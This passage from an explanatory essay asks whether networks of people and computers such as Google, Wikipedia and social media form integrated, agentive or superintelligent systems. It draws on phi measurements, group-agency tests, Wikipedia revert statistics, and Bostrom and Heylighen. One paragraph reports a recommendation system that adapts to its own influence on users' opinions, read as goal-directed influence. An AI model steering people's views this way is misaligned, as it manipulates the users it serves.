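Phi doesn't have this limitation, because researchers can in principle calculate it for a single system from a record of when each part was active. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed it as a measure of consciousness in the brain. *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction* (Engel and Malone, 2018) applied it to groups of people and computers.

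For a system X that consists of two parts, A and B, the version they used for small groups is

Φ = I(X₀; X₁) − [I(A₀; A₁) + I(B₀; B₁)]

The subscript 0 marks an earlier moment and 1 a later one. I(X₀; X₁) is the mutual information between the states at those two moments, which is how much knowing the earlier state reduces our uncertainty about the later one. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The formula takes the mutual information between the whole system's past and future, and subtracts the mutual information between each part's own past and future.

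Suppose A and B are lamps, and all four combinations of on and off are equally likely at the start. What phi comes to depends on the rule that the lamps follow:

| Rule | Whole | A alone | B alone | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lamp keeps its own state | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| B copies A's earlier state, and A changes at random | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Each lamp copies the other's earlier state | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |

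Under the first rule, we can predict the later states completely from the earlier ones, but we could do so just as well by watching each lamp separately, so phi is zero. Under the last rule, A's earlier state doesn't help us predict its next one, because that depends on B, so we have to watch both lamps to predict either of them.

A system therefore needs both variety and connection to have high phi. A digital camera with a million light sensors can be in an enormous number of states, but the camera's phi is zero because each sensor responds only to its own spot in the scene. Engel and Malone compare the camera with a car industry made up of small independent workshops. A single large company would have higher phi, because a delay in the engineering department affects manufacturing and sales.

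The lamp example also shows that phi doesn't measure usefulness. Two lamps that swap states forever have the highest phi possible for two lamps, but they do nothing useful. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether phi is related to a group's performance.

### Three tests of phi

Engel and Malone first studied 68 four-person groups that had already taken a test like Woolley's, either face to face or by text chat. For the face-to-face groups, software recorded who was speaking in each fifth of a second, but not what they said. Phi was highest when calculated between moments about two seconds apart, a plausible time for one person to respond to another. Groups with higher phi also tended to have higher c, with a correlation of 0.37, or 0.29 without one extreme group.

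A correlation of 0.37 explains about 14 percent of the variation in c, which is respectable for a measure that ignores what people say. But Woolley and colleagues had already found higher c in groups where people shared the talking more equally. Phi may be a complicated way to detect the same thing, since a member who hardly speaks adds little to phi. Engel and Malone say that simpler measures, such as equal participation, might predict performance equally well, but they didn't compare them with phi.

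The second study used the editing histories of 999 important Wikipedia articles. An editor counted as active when making an edit. In the 60 days before an article reached a new quality grade, phi tended to be higher the better that grade was. It was highest for articles about to reach the top two of the five grades studied and lowest for those about to reach the bottom grade. The result held after adjusting for the number of editors and how much each edited.

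This doesn't show that integration produced the quality. Editors who hope to get an article into the top class often ask others to review it, and the reviewers' requests prompt a burst of replies and corrections. The assessment itself might therefore raise phi. A stronger test would measure phi early in an article's history and check whether it predicts later quality.

Only the third study bears on the idea of a thinking network. It used recordings from a major Internet link in San Jose, California, between 2008 and 2014. About every six months in that period, Engel and Malone took one minute of traffic and noted which machines sent data in each tenth of a second. For each date, they calculated phi for 100 different samples of 100 machines and averaged the results. Average phi rose over the six years. The growth of the Internet can't directly explain this, because every sample had the same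 number of machines, and phi also rose when the researchers kept the number of data packets constant.

Still, several parts of the calculation make the rise less certain. New equipment at the recording site caused a drop in phi partway through, so the researchers adjusted the later figures upwards. In 67 percent of cases, the method first gave an impossible value or none, which they fixed by removing the least variable machines and trying again. In their main analysis, the rise appeared when they chose machines by following connections between them, but not when they picked machines at random. They had expected this, because 100 random machines out of several hundred thousand will rarely interact.

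Nobody had also measured whether the Internet of 2014 solved problems better than the Internet of 2008, and a rise in phi doesn't show that it did. A laptop streaming a film, for example, constantly exchanges data with a distant server, because it acknowledges the data it receives. More streaming might therefore raise phi without making anything more intelligent.

### What the approximation leaves out

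The original definition of phi requires a complete description of how each state of the system leads to the next. Nobody has one for a group of people, so Engel and Malone estimated phi from their observations. This assumes that the system's behaviour follows a stable pattern over the period observed, which they didn't test.

A second shortcut matters more for claims about the whole Internet. When a system has more than two parts, phi depends on how we divide it, and the definition calls for splitting the parts into two groups that are as independent as possible. Otherwise, two separate systems could look like one integrated system. But n parts can be split into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, which is 8,191 for 14 Wikipedia editors and more than 10²⁹ for 100 machines, far too many to check.

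For Wikipedia and the Internet, the researchers therefore treated every editor or machine as a separate part. In groups of up to 14 editors, where they could calculate both versions, the two had a correlation of 0.83, so the shortcut is reasonable for comparing small groups of editors. But it can fail badly as a test of whether a system is one whole.

In a system of four lamps where A swaps states with B and C swaps with D, dividing the lamps into those two pairs gives a phi of zero, which is correct because the pairs don't interact. Treating every lamp as a separate part gives a phi of 4 bits. Phi could likewise have risen in the Internet samples because more pairs of machines were engaged in separate exchanges. The study is evidence that interaction grew somewhere in the traffic, but not that the Internet was becoming a single integrated system.

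### Could the network be conscious?

Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness is integrated information, which phi measures. Engel and Malone write that well-performing groups seem to have the kinds of complexity that neuroscientists have proposed as necessary, but not sufficient, for consciousness. They don't conclude from the rise in the Internet's phi that it is becoming more conscious. Researchers still disagree about whether phi measures consciousness even in brains.

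Someone who accepts the theory has a further reason to reject the conclusion. A recent version includes an exclusion rule: when one system contains others, only the level with the highest phi can be conscious. A network of people contains their brains, so if the network had higher phi than the brains, its members would stop being conscious. Since people who use the Internet plainly remain conscious, a supporter of the theory should conclude that the network is not. This reasoning doesn't apply to a network of computers without its users, but the global brain is supposed to include the users.

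The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. On that view, a brain is presumably conscious because of how its parts work together. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States, considered as one thing made of its people, has the features that materialists usually associate with consciousness. Its parts exchange huge amounts of information, and it responds to threats, takes in resources and keeps track of its own condition.

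Schwitzgebel uses imaginary aliens to answer the natural objection that the United States can't be conscious because its parts are scattered and are themselves people. If we met intelligent creatures whose brains were spread across detachable limbs, or who had insect colonies in their heads instead of neurons, we would probably accept that they were conscious. It would then look like prejudice to deny that the United States is conscious just because it is scattered or made of smaller creatures.

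The exclusion rule would block this argument, but a materialist who doesn't already accept integrated information theory has little reason to adopt the rule. It also seems odd that a person's consciousness should depend on how much integrated information there is in some larger system around them. Schwitzgebel's argument is weak in its step from a list of features to consciousness. Materialists don't agree on which features are enough, and a country might have every feature on the list but lack something in brains that nobody has yet identified. His conclusion also assumes materialism, so a reader who finds it absurd can take it as a reason to doubt materialism.

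The argument is at least as strong for Google, Wikipedia and their users as it is for a country, but no measurement available now could settle it. Intelligence can be measured without settling it, because a network could solve problems superbly without having any experience, and might conceivably have experiences while solving problems badly.

### What a test of the whole web would need

Researchers designing a general test would first have to specify what it measures. If a thousand volunteers answer questions with Google's help, their scores measure the performance of people who use the network. To test the network itself, researchers would have to give it a problem and let its members organise the work, as DARPA did with the balloons.

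The problems would also have to be varied, and chosen by someone who didn't know what the network was good at. Otherwise the score would depend on whether the tasks were more like finding balloons, which the web does well, or identifying a bomber from photographs, which it does badly. Some problems would have to be new, because a search engine can return a stored answer to a familiar question. The answers would need checking against evidence from outside the network, since ratings by its users could contain the same errors.

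We could conclude that the network adds something only if it scored higher than its best members, not just its average member, and higher than the same number of people working without it. In the study by Blanchard and colleagues, pairs solved 80 percent of their puzzles, against 69 percent for people working alone, but the 69 percent is the average for the two members of a pair, not the score of the better one.

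No such test seems to exist. The closest examples, such as the balloon contest or the experiment that removed Wikipedia from people's search results, each cover one function. A more modest version might be possible for Wikipedia, which has hundreds of language editions. Researchers could give each edition the same varied tasks, such as correcting planted errors on a test site, covering a sudden event and settling a dispute over sources, and see whether the editions that do well on one task also do well on the rest. That would give something like c for communities of thousands of people, although only for the kinds of work an encyclopedia requires.

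## Whether such a system counts as a single agent

A group can be good at solving problems without being an agent. A stock market, for example, sets prices but has no goals. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes human societies in general as turning scattered information into collective judgments and coordinated action. This description covers both markets and governments, so evidence that a network processes information well doesn't settle whether it is one agent or many.

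An agent is a system that has goals and a representation of its surroundings, and acts on the basis of both. A group agent is a group that itself meets these conditions, whatever its members individually believe and want. The usual examples are companies, courts, churches and states. It is much less clear whether a search engine with its users, an encyclopedia with its editors or a crowd of protesters is a group agent, and the main tests of agency sometimes give different results.

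### Three tests of agency

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out an influential account of group agency in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises it, an agent is anything that has beliefs, desires or preferences, and the capacity to process and act on them. For example, an airline that expects fuel prices to rise and wants to protect its profits may buy fuel in advance, even if its pilots don't know or care about the price. An agent's beliefs and goals also have to fit together over time. If the airline's board bought fuel in March, sold it in April and bought it back in May, all on the same evidence, it would be hard to say what the airline believed.

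*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) argues that a group's beliefs can be more than a metaphor. List says that if we can't explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one. Economists, for example, explain a firm's behaviour by assuming that the firm wants to maximise profit. The argument doesn't apply to the pedestrians on a street, because treating them as one agent explains nothing about them. List also excludes workers on strike, who act together and may share intentions but remain separate agents.

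The philosopher Daniel Dennett's test for agency is whether we can predict a system well by treating it as though it had beliefs and goals. In a passage that List quotes, Dennett requires the system to be "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. One successful prediction isn't enough, because a single success is easy to get. Saying that a river wants to reach the sea, for example, adds nothing to what gravity already explains. For Dennett, a system that passes this test is an agent, and there is no further fact to discover. List treats passing only as good evidence of agency, so a system could pass without being an agent.

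Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, test what a system would do if things were different. They count it as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. In their first example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

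0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Now suppose the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three quarters of the time. A mouse that learns this will set off to the left to end up on the right. Its goal is the same, but it behaves differently because its actions now have different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block it would not adapt to a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent, however well it blocks the water.

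This test can give two answers for the same device. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They also warn that the answer depends on which variables a researcher includes. Both points matter for systems like Google, in which people continually redesign the software.

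### Three editors and one source

A group can fail List and Pettit's test even if all its members are consistent, because majority votes on connected questions may contradict each other. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three Wikipedia editors have to decide whether a claim about purring should stay in an article. They agree that it should stay if and only if its source is reliable and supports the claim.

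| | Is the source reliable? | Does it support the claim? | Should the claim stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group's majority answers are inconsistent even though each editor's own answers are consistent. Most editors say the source is reliable, most say it supports the claim, and most say the claim should be removed.

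This contradiction needn't be rare. If each editor is equally likely to say yes or no to each of the first two questions, independently of everything else, three editors produce it in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 percent. The figure approaches 25 percent as the group grows, because both premises win a narrow majority about a quarter of the time, while only about a quarter of the members accept both. Real editors read the same source, so as a group they probably contradict themselves less often than this.

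The editors could vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion. The claim then stays, although two of the three wanted it removed. This procedure also rewards dishonesty. Ben thinks the source is reliable, but if he votes that it isn't, the majority on that question changes and the claim is removed, as he wanted.

Voting only on the conclusion removes the claim and gives Ben no reason to lie. But the group then has no view on the source, so when another article cites it, the editors have to start again and may well treat it differently.

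They could also vote on the questions one at a time and require each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones. If they vote on both premises first, the claim stays. If they first agree that the source is reliable and then vote to remove the claim, they have to conclude that the source doesn't support it, even though two of them think it does. So whoever sets the order can decide the result.

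Requiring more than two thirds of the votes for any answer also prevents the contradiction. If more than two thirds accepted each premise and more than two thirds rejected the conclusion, fewer than a third would dissent on each point. At least one editor would then hold all three positions, which no consistent person can do. But the rule can leave questions undecided. With three editors it requires unanimity, so Ana, Ben and Chloe would decide nothing. Similarly, most Community Notes remain undecided because the system requires agreement across political lines.

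The editors could obey one member, but the result would hardly be a group judgment. List points to formal proofs that the difficulty is general. To be reliably consistent, a group usually can't base its view on a question only on what its members think about that question. The group may even hold a view that no member shares. Suppose the claim must also be relevant to the article, and each of the three editors rejects a different one of the three requirements. Each requirement passes two to one, so the claim stays, although all three editors want it removed. Such cases are the best reason to say that a group's judgments can belong to the group rather than its members.

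Wikipedia's editors usually argue instead of voting, and some change their minds before anybody counts opinions. They keep written policies, and the English Wikipedia has a public list of earlier conclusions about frequently cited sources. When editors follow that list, the community's earlier conclusions constrain its later decisions. These practices give the community some coherence over time, but nobody checks that its millions of articles agree with each other.

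### A law of reverts

The physicist-turned-social-scientist Simon DeDeo looked for a group mind in how editors behave rather than in how they reach decisions. DeDeo (2014), in *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia*, studied 62 heavily edited pages, on subjects from Islam to the Xbox 360. They had 979,426 edits by about 224,000 usernames and internet addresses. He sorted the edits into reverts and everything else, and asked how the chance of a revert changes as peaceful edits accumulate. After k peaceful edits since the last revert, the chance is

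P(revert) = p/(k + 1)^a

where p is the chance that another revert follows immediately and a sets how fast the chance falls. Across the pages, a averaged 0.5, give or take 0.1, so the chance falls roughly with the square root of the number of edits.

Suppose p is 0.4. After 3 peaceful edits the chance of a revert is 0.4/2, or 0.2, and after 15 it is 0.4/4, or 0.1. Under the law, about 10 percent of reverts lead to ten peaceful edits in a row, compared with about 0.6 percent if the chance stayed at 0.4.

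More than 80 percent of these peaceful runs end within a day, and over 85 percent of those longer than one edit involve at least three editors. More than half of the editors are active on a page for less than a day in total, so they have little time to get to know each other.

DeDeo first tried to explain reverts with a simple game. Each editor sees whether the previous editor reverted somebody, and then either reverts or cooperates without knowing who will come next. Reverting a cooperative editor earns w, which is more than the c that two cooperating editors each get. But cooperation also brings some satisfaction from following the norm against reverts. This satisfaction varies between people, up to a maximum of ε. If editors' expectations about each other are correct, then in one simple version of the game

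P(revert) = (w − c)/ε

The right-hand side doesn't contain k, so the game wrongly predicts that the chance stays constant. To match the data, ε has to grow as the peace continues. For the chance to fall from 0.4 to 0.1, the norm has to become four times as important to editors within 15 edits.

He draws three theses from this. The first is that both beliefs and desires must change systematically, because a larger ε makes people value cooperation more and changes what they expect of others. The second is that these beliefs and desires don't correspond to those of any particular editors, who come and go too quickly to model each other individually. The third, which he infers from the first two, is that psychological laws about the group's own mental states should explain why the revert law is so reliable.

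DeDeo also looked at editors who had already worked on the page within its last ten edits. Their chance of reverting started at about the same level but fell roughly as 1/k, so a was close to 1. With p at 0.4 for both groups, the chances would be:

| Peaceful edits so far | All editors (a = 0.5) | Recent editors (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

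By contrast, people who had recently written on the talk page behaved much like those who hadn't, even when he extended the period to the last 100 edits. He thinks discussion probably does change individual minds, but not in ways that visibly change the group as a whole. This needn't conflict with Crowston and Rezgui's finding that discussed edits can improve an article, because article quality and the number of reverts are different outcomes.

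DeDeo argues that editors interact too rarely for Wikipedia to have experiences, at least according to theories that link consciousness to integration.

### Whether individuals can explain the law

The law seems fairly robust. The standard method counts an edit as a revert only if it restores an earlier version of the whole page, so it misses cases where an editor deletes one old sentence but keeps later additions. When DeDeo included these cases for the page on George W. Bush, the number of reverts rose from 14,976 to 15,982, but *a* fell only from 0.41 to 0.38.

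The step from the law to group mental states is much weaker, because the same pattern can appear when nobody's attitude changes. Suppose each run of edits has its own fixed chance of a revert. The chance is high when a page is in the news and low when a few patient regulars are at work. Immediately after a revert, we don't know which kind of run has begun, but each peaceful edit makes a calm one more likely. If these fixed chances follow a certain standard distribution with an average of 0.4 (a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 3), the chance of a revert after k peaceful edits is

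2/(k + 5)

This gives 0.4 at the start, 0.25 after 3 edits and 0.1 after 15, close to the law's 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The two formulas differ more over long runs, but a different spread of fixed chances could also produce a square-root decline.

An earlier paper, DeDeo's *Collective Phenomena and Non-Finite State Computation in a Human Social System* (2012), partly addresses this. It compared a version of the law with a sum of exponential declines, the pattern expected from a process with a limited number of internal states. The law fit better on eight of the ten most-edited pages. The two exceptions were lists of deaths in 2007 and 2008, whose entries have little to do with each other. On the Bush page, the sum needed eight adjustable numbers to fit as well as the law did with three.

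That is good evidence against a handful of distinct moods on a page. But the comparison didn't include a smooth spread of fixed chances, like the one above, which needs only two adjustable numbers. DeDeo concedes that a spread of different individuals could explain the similar pattern he found in runs of edits by single users. He thinks the pattern's different shape for many users points to some interaction between them. He leaves open whether the "memory" of past cooperation lies in the text of the page or in relations between editors.

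At least part of the faster decline among recent editors could come from a change in who counts as a recent editor, rather than from people learning to cooperate. Once a page has had ten peaceful edits in a row, everyone who worked on it within the last ten edits has just made a peaceful one, so the group no longer includes people who came only to revert others.

Editors may also respond to the page's history. *Major Transitions in Political Order* (DeDeo, 2016) describes how people and some other animals use rough summaries of their group, such as who has power, to decide what to do. An editor who sees a long history without reverts may conclude that the page is calm and decide not to start a fight. The state of the group then affects what editors do through what each of them believes about it.

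Even if all these explanations failed, a simple law would not amount to a belief. The pressure of a gas follows a simple law that does not refer to individual molecules, but a gas has no beliefs. A belief is about something, can be mistaken, and leads to different actions when combined with different goals. The revert law predicts one kind of action and does not specify what the group takes to be true. DeDeo links the law to beliefs and desires using a game whose players already have them. He shows that describing a group can be simpler than describing everyone in it, which gives some support to group agency on Dennett's test but very little on the other two.

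### Which systems pass

The answers for Google, Wikipedia and online protests depend heavily on how much of the surrounding network we include:

| | List and Pettit | Dennett | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, the company | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Google with searchers and website owners | Fails | Mostly fails | Depends on the boundary |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Passes | Passes | Passes |
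| A Wikipedia edition and its editors | Passes for rules, not for articles | Partly passes | Passes for rules |
| A protest that spreads online | Fails | Mostly fails | Mostly fails |
| Nepal's Discord assembly | Passes briefly | Unclear | Untested |

These are judgments from the evidence on each system, since nobody has run all three tests on them formally.

Google, the company, is an ordinary group agent. It collects information about its search results, aims to improve them and to make money, and has managers who settle conflicts between these goals. When spammers made links less informative, its engineers developed new signals, the kind of adaptation Kenton and colleagues look for.

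A frozen copy of the ranking software is more like the thermostat because it can't adapt if its results start to affect people differently, while the software and the engineers who retrain it can adapt together. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for AI systems that learn from rewards, generally counting the training process as an agent but not the finished system.

The larger network that includes searchers and website owners has something like beliefs, in the index and the click records, but it has no common goal. A searcher wants an answer, a spammer wants visitors and the company wants revenue. The company can overrule a spammer, but no procedure decides what all of them together want, so the network fails List and Pettit's test. It also does badly on Dennett's test, because treating the whole network as one agent looking for the best pages would not lead anyone to expect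 link farms, as treating its members as opponents with different interests would.

On the third test, the result depends on how much detail the researcher includes. A model that contains only queries, results and satisfied searchers may show one agent, which changes its results when people's needs change. A model that also includes the website owners' decisions and the visits they want shows several agents. Both models may be accurate. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another predicts their rewards. A detailed model of that system has two agents and a coarser one has a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

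The method mistakenly merges separate agents that share a goal. In an example with a person and a robot that helps the person, it assigns all the decisions to one agent. It could likewise merge a searcher and a search engine because both aim for a good answer, so a finding that they are one agent would need other support.

The Wikimedia Foundation has staff, money and a strategy, and it qualifies as a single agent as easily as Google does. But volunteers write the encyclopedia, so the foundation's agency doesn't make Wikipedia as a whole an agent.

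The editors of a Wikipedia edition come closest to being a group agent when they make rules. Before the German Wikipedia banned AI-generated text, its editors debated the threat and voted, and the result also bound the 108 people who had voted against it. List allows for deep conflicts within a group agent, so their disagreement doesn't rule one out. The decision also fits the third test, because the community changed its rules after language models had made bad edits harder to recognise and the usual patrols therefore less effective.

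Wikipedia's articles are less like the beliefs of one agent. Two articles can contradict each other for years without anybody noticing, and during an edit war editors may reverse a page's claims within an hour. Dennett's test gives a mixed result. If we assume that Wikipedia wants a neutral and well-sourced encyclopedia, we can predict that an obscenity will soon disappear and that somebody may challenge an unsourced claim. But to predict which subjects get good articles, we have to know what interests the volunteers.

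The protests that spread through Twitter in Spain resemble List's strike. Many people acted together for similar reasons, but a cascade has no procedure for forming a judgment or choosing a goal. Attributing goals to the crowd is also a poor way to predict its behavior. In Granovetter's model, replacing one person can decide whether a crowd riots, so predicting a riot would require knowing each person's threshold for joining.

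Tufekci describes a "tactical freeze", in which a movement keeps repeating a tactic after the government has adapted to it. This is almost exactly a failure of the third test. Individual protesters can still adapt, for example by going home, but that shrinks the crowd without giving it a new plan.

Nepal's protesters came closer to being a single agent for a few days because they had a procedure for making decisions together on their Discord server. They wanted an interim leader, judged Sushila Karki the best candidate, and put her forward. This roughly meets List and Pettit's conditions, but for only one important decision. A year later, participants disagreed about what the movement had achieved, and they had no similar procedure for settling the question on behalf of everyone. If a core group of organisers really chose Karki, as one critic suggested, that group is more plausibly the agent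 than the thousands of people on the server.

A social media feed may come closer to being an agent than the protests people organise on it. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommendation system that uses a model of user behaviour to choose posts people will click on. If engineers train that model on past users, and posts begin to affect people's opinions differently, the model and its recommendations will change too. The system therefore adapts to its own influence on people, and Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence. As with Google's ranking, this applies to the feed together with its training process, but not to a copy of the software that is no longer being trained.

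Google, Wikipedia and social media together are even harder to treat as one agent, because each makes decisions in its own way and no common procedure resolves conflicts between them. For example, Google's fact panels reduce visits to Wikipedia. Google could weigh this loss against the benefit to its users, but Wikipedia's editors had no vote in the decision to show the panels.

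## Whether a network of people and computers could become superintelligent

Google, Wikipedia and social media could together be superintelligent without being a single agent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This definition is about performance, so the members needn't share a goal. The dispute is therefore mostly about which tasks a network gets better at when it grows or reorganises.

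### Bostrom's network path

The book discusses several routes to superintelligence, including AI, computer emulation of brains, biological enhancement of people and the gradual improvement of networks and organisations. *SRG 4*, a reading group's notes on the book, lists things that could improve networks and organisations, such as better communication channels, better incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways to pool information. It also lists the Internet as a whole as a network that might become superintelligent.

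Bostrom distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people do things that other animals can't. A collective superintelligence is best at tasks that divide into parts its members can work on at the same time.

The difference matters even for small tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives the example of somebody looking for a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at normal speed would find it only a bit sooner than one. If there were ten facts to find, each person could look for one.

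The three forms are less distinct in the long run, because each could produce the others. A society with enough collective intelligence might invent a mind that is faster or deeper than any of its members' minds, so a network could invent a superintelligence without becoming one itself.

To show what size alone might achieve, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with a million times Earth's population. If a genius like Newton or Einstein appears once in every 10 billion people, about 700,000 of them would be alive at once. One member of the reading group objected that the modern world has far more scientists and composers than the eighteenth century had, but not a thousand Newtons or Mozarts. He blamed the way research is organised, because scientists can read only so many papers, so when a field grows, most of the extra work goes unnoticed.

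Others in the discussion thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist recalled that the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, had been fairly simple, but that a few years later a publishable experiment required stacking several clean layers without letting them short-circuit. Better organisation could solve the problem of unread papers, but harder questions would slow down even a perfectly organised community.

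Bostrom also considers the idea that the Internet might one day "wake up" and become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He finds it conceivable that a web-based system with enough computing power could lack only one crucial ingredient, and become superintelligent when somebody supplied it. But he thinks it more plausible that engineers would spend many years improving search, data formats and software agents until these formed the basis of a more unified intelligence. He recognises that the network path would then have merged with the path through AI.

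### Heylighen's benevolent global brain

Heylighen expects the network itself to become superintelligent. Heylighen (2013) argues in *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* that a coming explosion in intelligence will happen across all the people and artifacts that the Internet connects, rather than inside a single AI system, and that the resulting global brain will deal with the problems of society as a whole. Heylighen predicts that within a few decades it could have practical versions of four attributes traditionally attributed to God: omniscience, omnipresence, omnipotence and omnibenevolence.

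The first two are the easiest to imagine, since anybody with a phone can already look up a lot of what other people know from almost anywhere. Benevolence needs a separate argument, because a very capable system can still harm people. The most natural argument starts from Heylighen's claim that global interactions have made people so dependent on each other that they form a single superorganism, an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. A superorganism that included everyone would have no outsiders to exploit, and it would damage itself by harming its members.

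This gives some reason for optimism about cooperation, but it doesn't support anything close to omnibenevolence. Bodies depend on their cells and still discard millions of them every day. A global network could likewise depend on people in general while treating particular people badly, especially those who contribute little to it. The argument also assumes that the network would act in the interests of the whole, but the network has no procedure for deciding what those interests are.

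Bostrom points out that a society with more collective intelligence isn't necessarily better off or even wiser, where wisdom means getting the important things approximately right. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) thinks that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain network, but she associates this with surveillance and manipulation. Heylighen concedes that there are many dangers on the way. He presents his forecast partly to counter gloomy predictions about superintelligent robots and other technologies, which he thinks leave out what self-organisation can do.

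### A web that learns from its readers

Heylighen's forecast requires the network to improve by some means besides adding people. The most concrete account of how this might happen is the method he and Johan Bollen proposed in the 1990s, in which links grow stronger when people use them.

Suppose the page on purring links to a page on cat breeds with a strength of 5 and to a page on vibration with a strength of 2. The software lists stronger links first. Ten readers go from purring to vibration and then to a page on bone healing, perhaps because they have heard that vibration helps bones mend. Each step a reader takes adds 1 to the link between the two pages and a smaller amount, say 0.3, to the link in the reverse direction. Each reader also adds, say, 0.5 to the link from purring to bone healing, because they reached that page one step after vibration.

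| Link | Before | After ten readers |
|---|---|---|
| Purring to cat breeds | 5 | 5 |
| Purring to vibration | 2 | 12 |
| Purring to bone healing | None | 5 |
| Vibration to purring | None | 3 |

The link to vibration has moved to the top of the list. The purring page also has a new link to bone healing that no writer added. If the next reader follows it, its strength rises to 6 and it moves above the link to cat breeds. Nobody has to understand why the pages are related, and readers don't need to know that they are reorganising the web.

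Bollen and Heylighen tried the method on a small network of common English nouns, which started with random links. Visitors saw one noun with a list of others and chose the one that seemed most closely related. The software then adjusted the links and offered a new list. Over time, strong links formed between words that people associate with each other.

The experiment showed that a network can acquire a sensible structure from many small choices. But the visitors already knew which words went together, so the network's structure only reflected what they knew. Like Google's click counts, the method also tends to reinforce its own ranking. It makes knowledge easier to find, but a superintelligence would also have to solve problems that nobody in the network had yet solved.

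### Breadth without depth

Companies are a useful test of whether people can combine into a superintelligence, because they are much better organised than the web. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues against this, on the grounds that companies far exceed individuals on tasks that many people can share, but not on tasks that one mind has to do as a whole. Arbital is a website whose articles on AI are mostly by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of superintelligence.

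Boeing can design a much better airliner than any of its engineers could design alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play the board game Go in 2010, it could have let its strongest employee play, but it probably couldn't have played far above that person's level or beaten the world champion. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles makes the same argument about the computer game StarCraft, in which a team of fairly good players sharing one army will lose to a single very good player.

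People have to communicate in words, which are slow and lose a lot of detail. The parts of one brain exchange far more information than people in a meeting can. Some problems may need what Arbital calls "one BIG brain", and a company can't build one by hiring. It also can't redesign its employees' minds. It can change its procedures, but attempts to do so often produce bureaucracy.

Experiments on small groups partly fit this picture. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* summarises a few, most from before 1960. In a 1938 study by Thorndike, groups did better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. A group can easily divide the work of solving a crossword, because anyone who knows an answer can write it in, but whoever makes one has to keep the whole grid consistent. In a 1952 study by Taylor and Faust, groups beat individuals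 at a game like twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs. These are small laboratory studies, so they can't establish what a well-organised institution could do.

A commenter on AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* suggests that sufficiently clever organisation could let many people work together to emulate a single greater mind. In principle this seems right. If people exchanged slips of paper according to rules, they could carry out any computation, including one that imitated a brain. But assigning one person to each of a brain's about 100 billion neurons would require around 12 times the world's population. If each person took ten seconds to do what a neuron does in a hundredth of a second, a minute of thought would take nearly 17 hours. The participants' own intelligence would also go unused, since they would only be following rules.

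This doesn't rule out more practical kinds of organisation, but it is up to those who believe in them to describe one. Networks of AI agents also might not be limited, as people are, by the slowness of words.

### What institutions already do

In a talk at Harvard in November 2025, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which all have capabilities that individuals lack (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). He considers it a mistake to picture superintelligence as a machine that works apart from people, because a system without human feedback is dangerous and less useful.

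Science is probably Weyl's best example, although it wasn't on his list. No physicist could repeat every experiment on which modern physics depends, and the knowledge outlives everyone who produced it. Science also does more than speed up one person's work, since even someone who lived for a thousand years would lack the variety of training and equipment it requires. Arbital accepts that groups can do what individuals can't, so its disagreement with Weyl is largely about whether that is enough to count as superintelligence.

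Markets are good at pooling predictions about events that people can soon check, but there is no comparable method for pooling strategic judgment. Short-term changes in a large company's share price are very hard to predict because the price already reflects what many traders know. Yet the company itself may be making mistakes that outsiders can see, and its share price sometimes rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive. A commenter on AI Impacts points out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market that would design a better nuclear reactor than any engineer could propose.

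*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations look more intelligent if we count their computers as part of them. Many organisations also work hard to improve their own abilities. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that organisations are less versatile than people. A firm that excels at trading shares isn't usually also the best at writing novels and proving theorems. But an organisation can hire a novelist, so it may be narrow because of its purpose rather than a limit on its ability. The objection about depth still applies, though, because the organisation may not be able to write a better novel than its best novelist could.

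### The limit on parallel work

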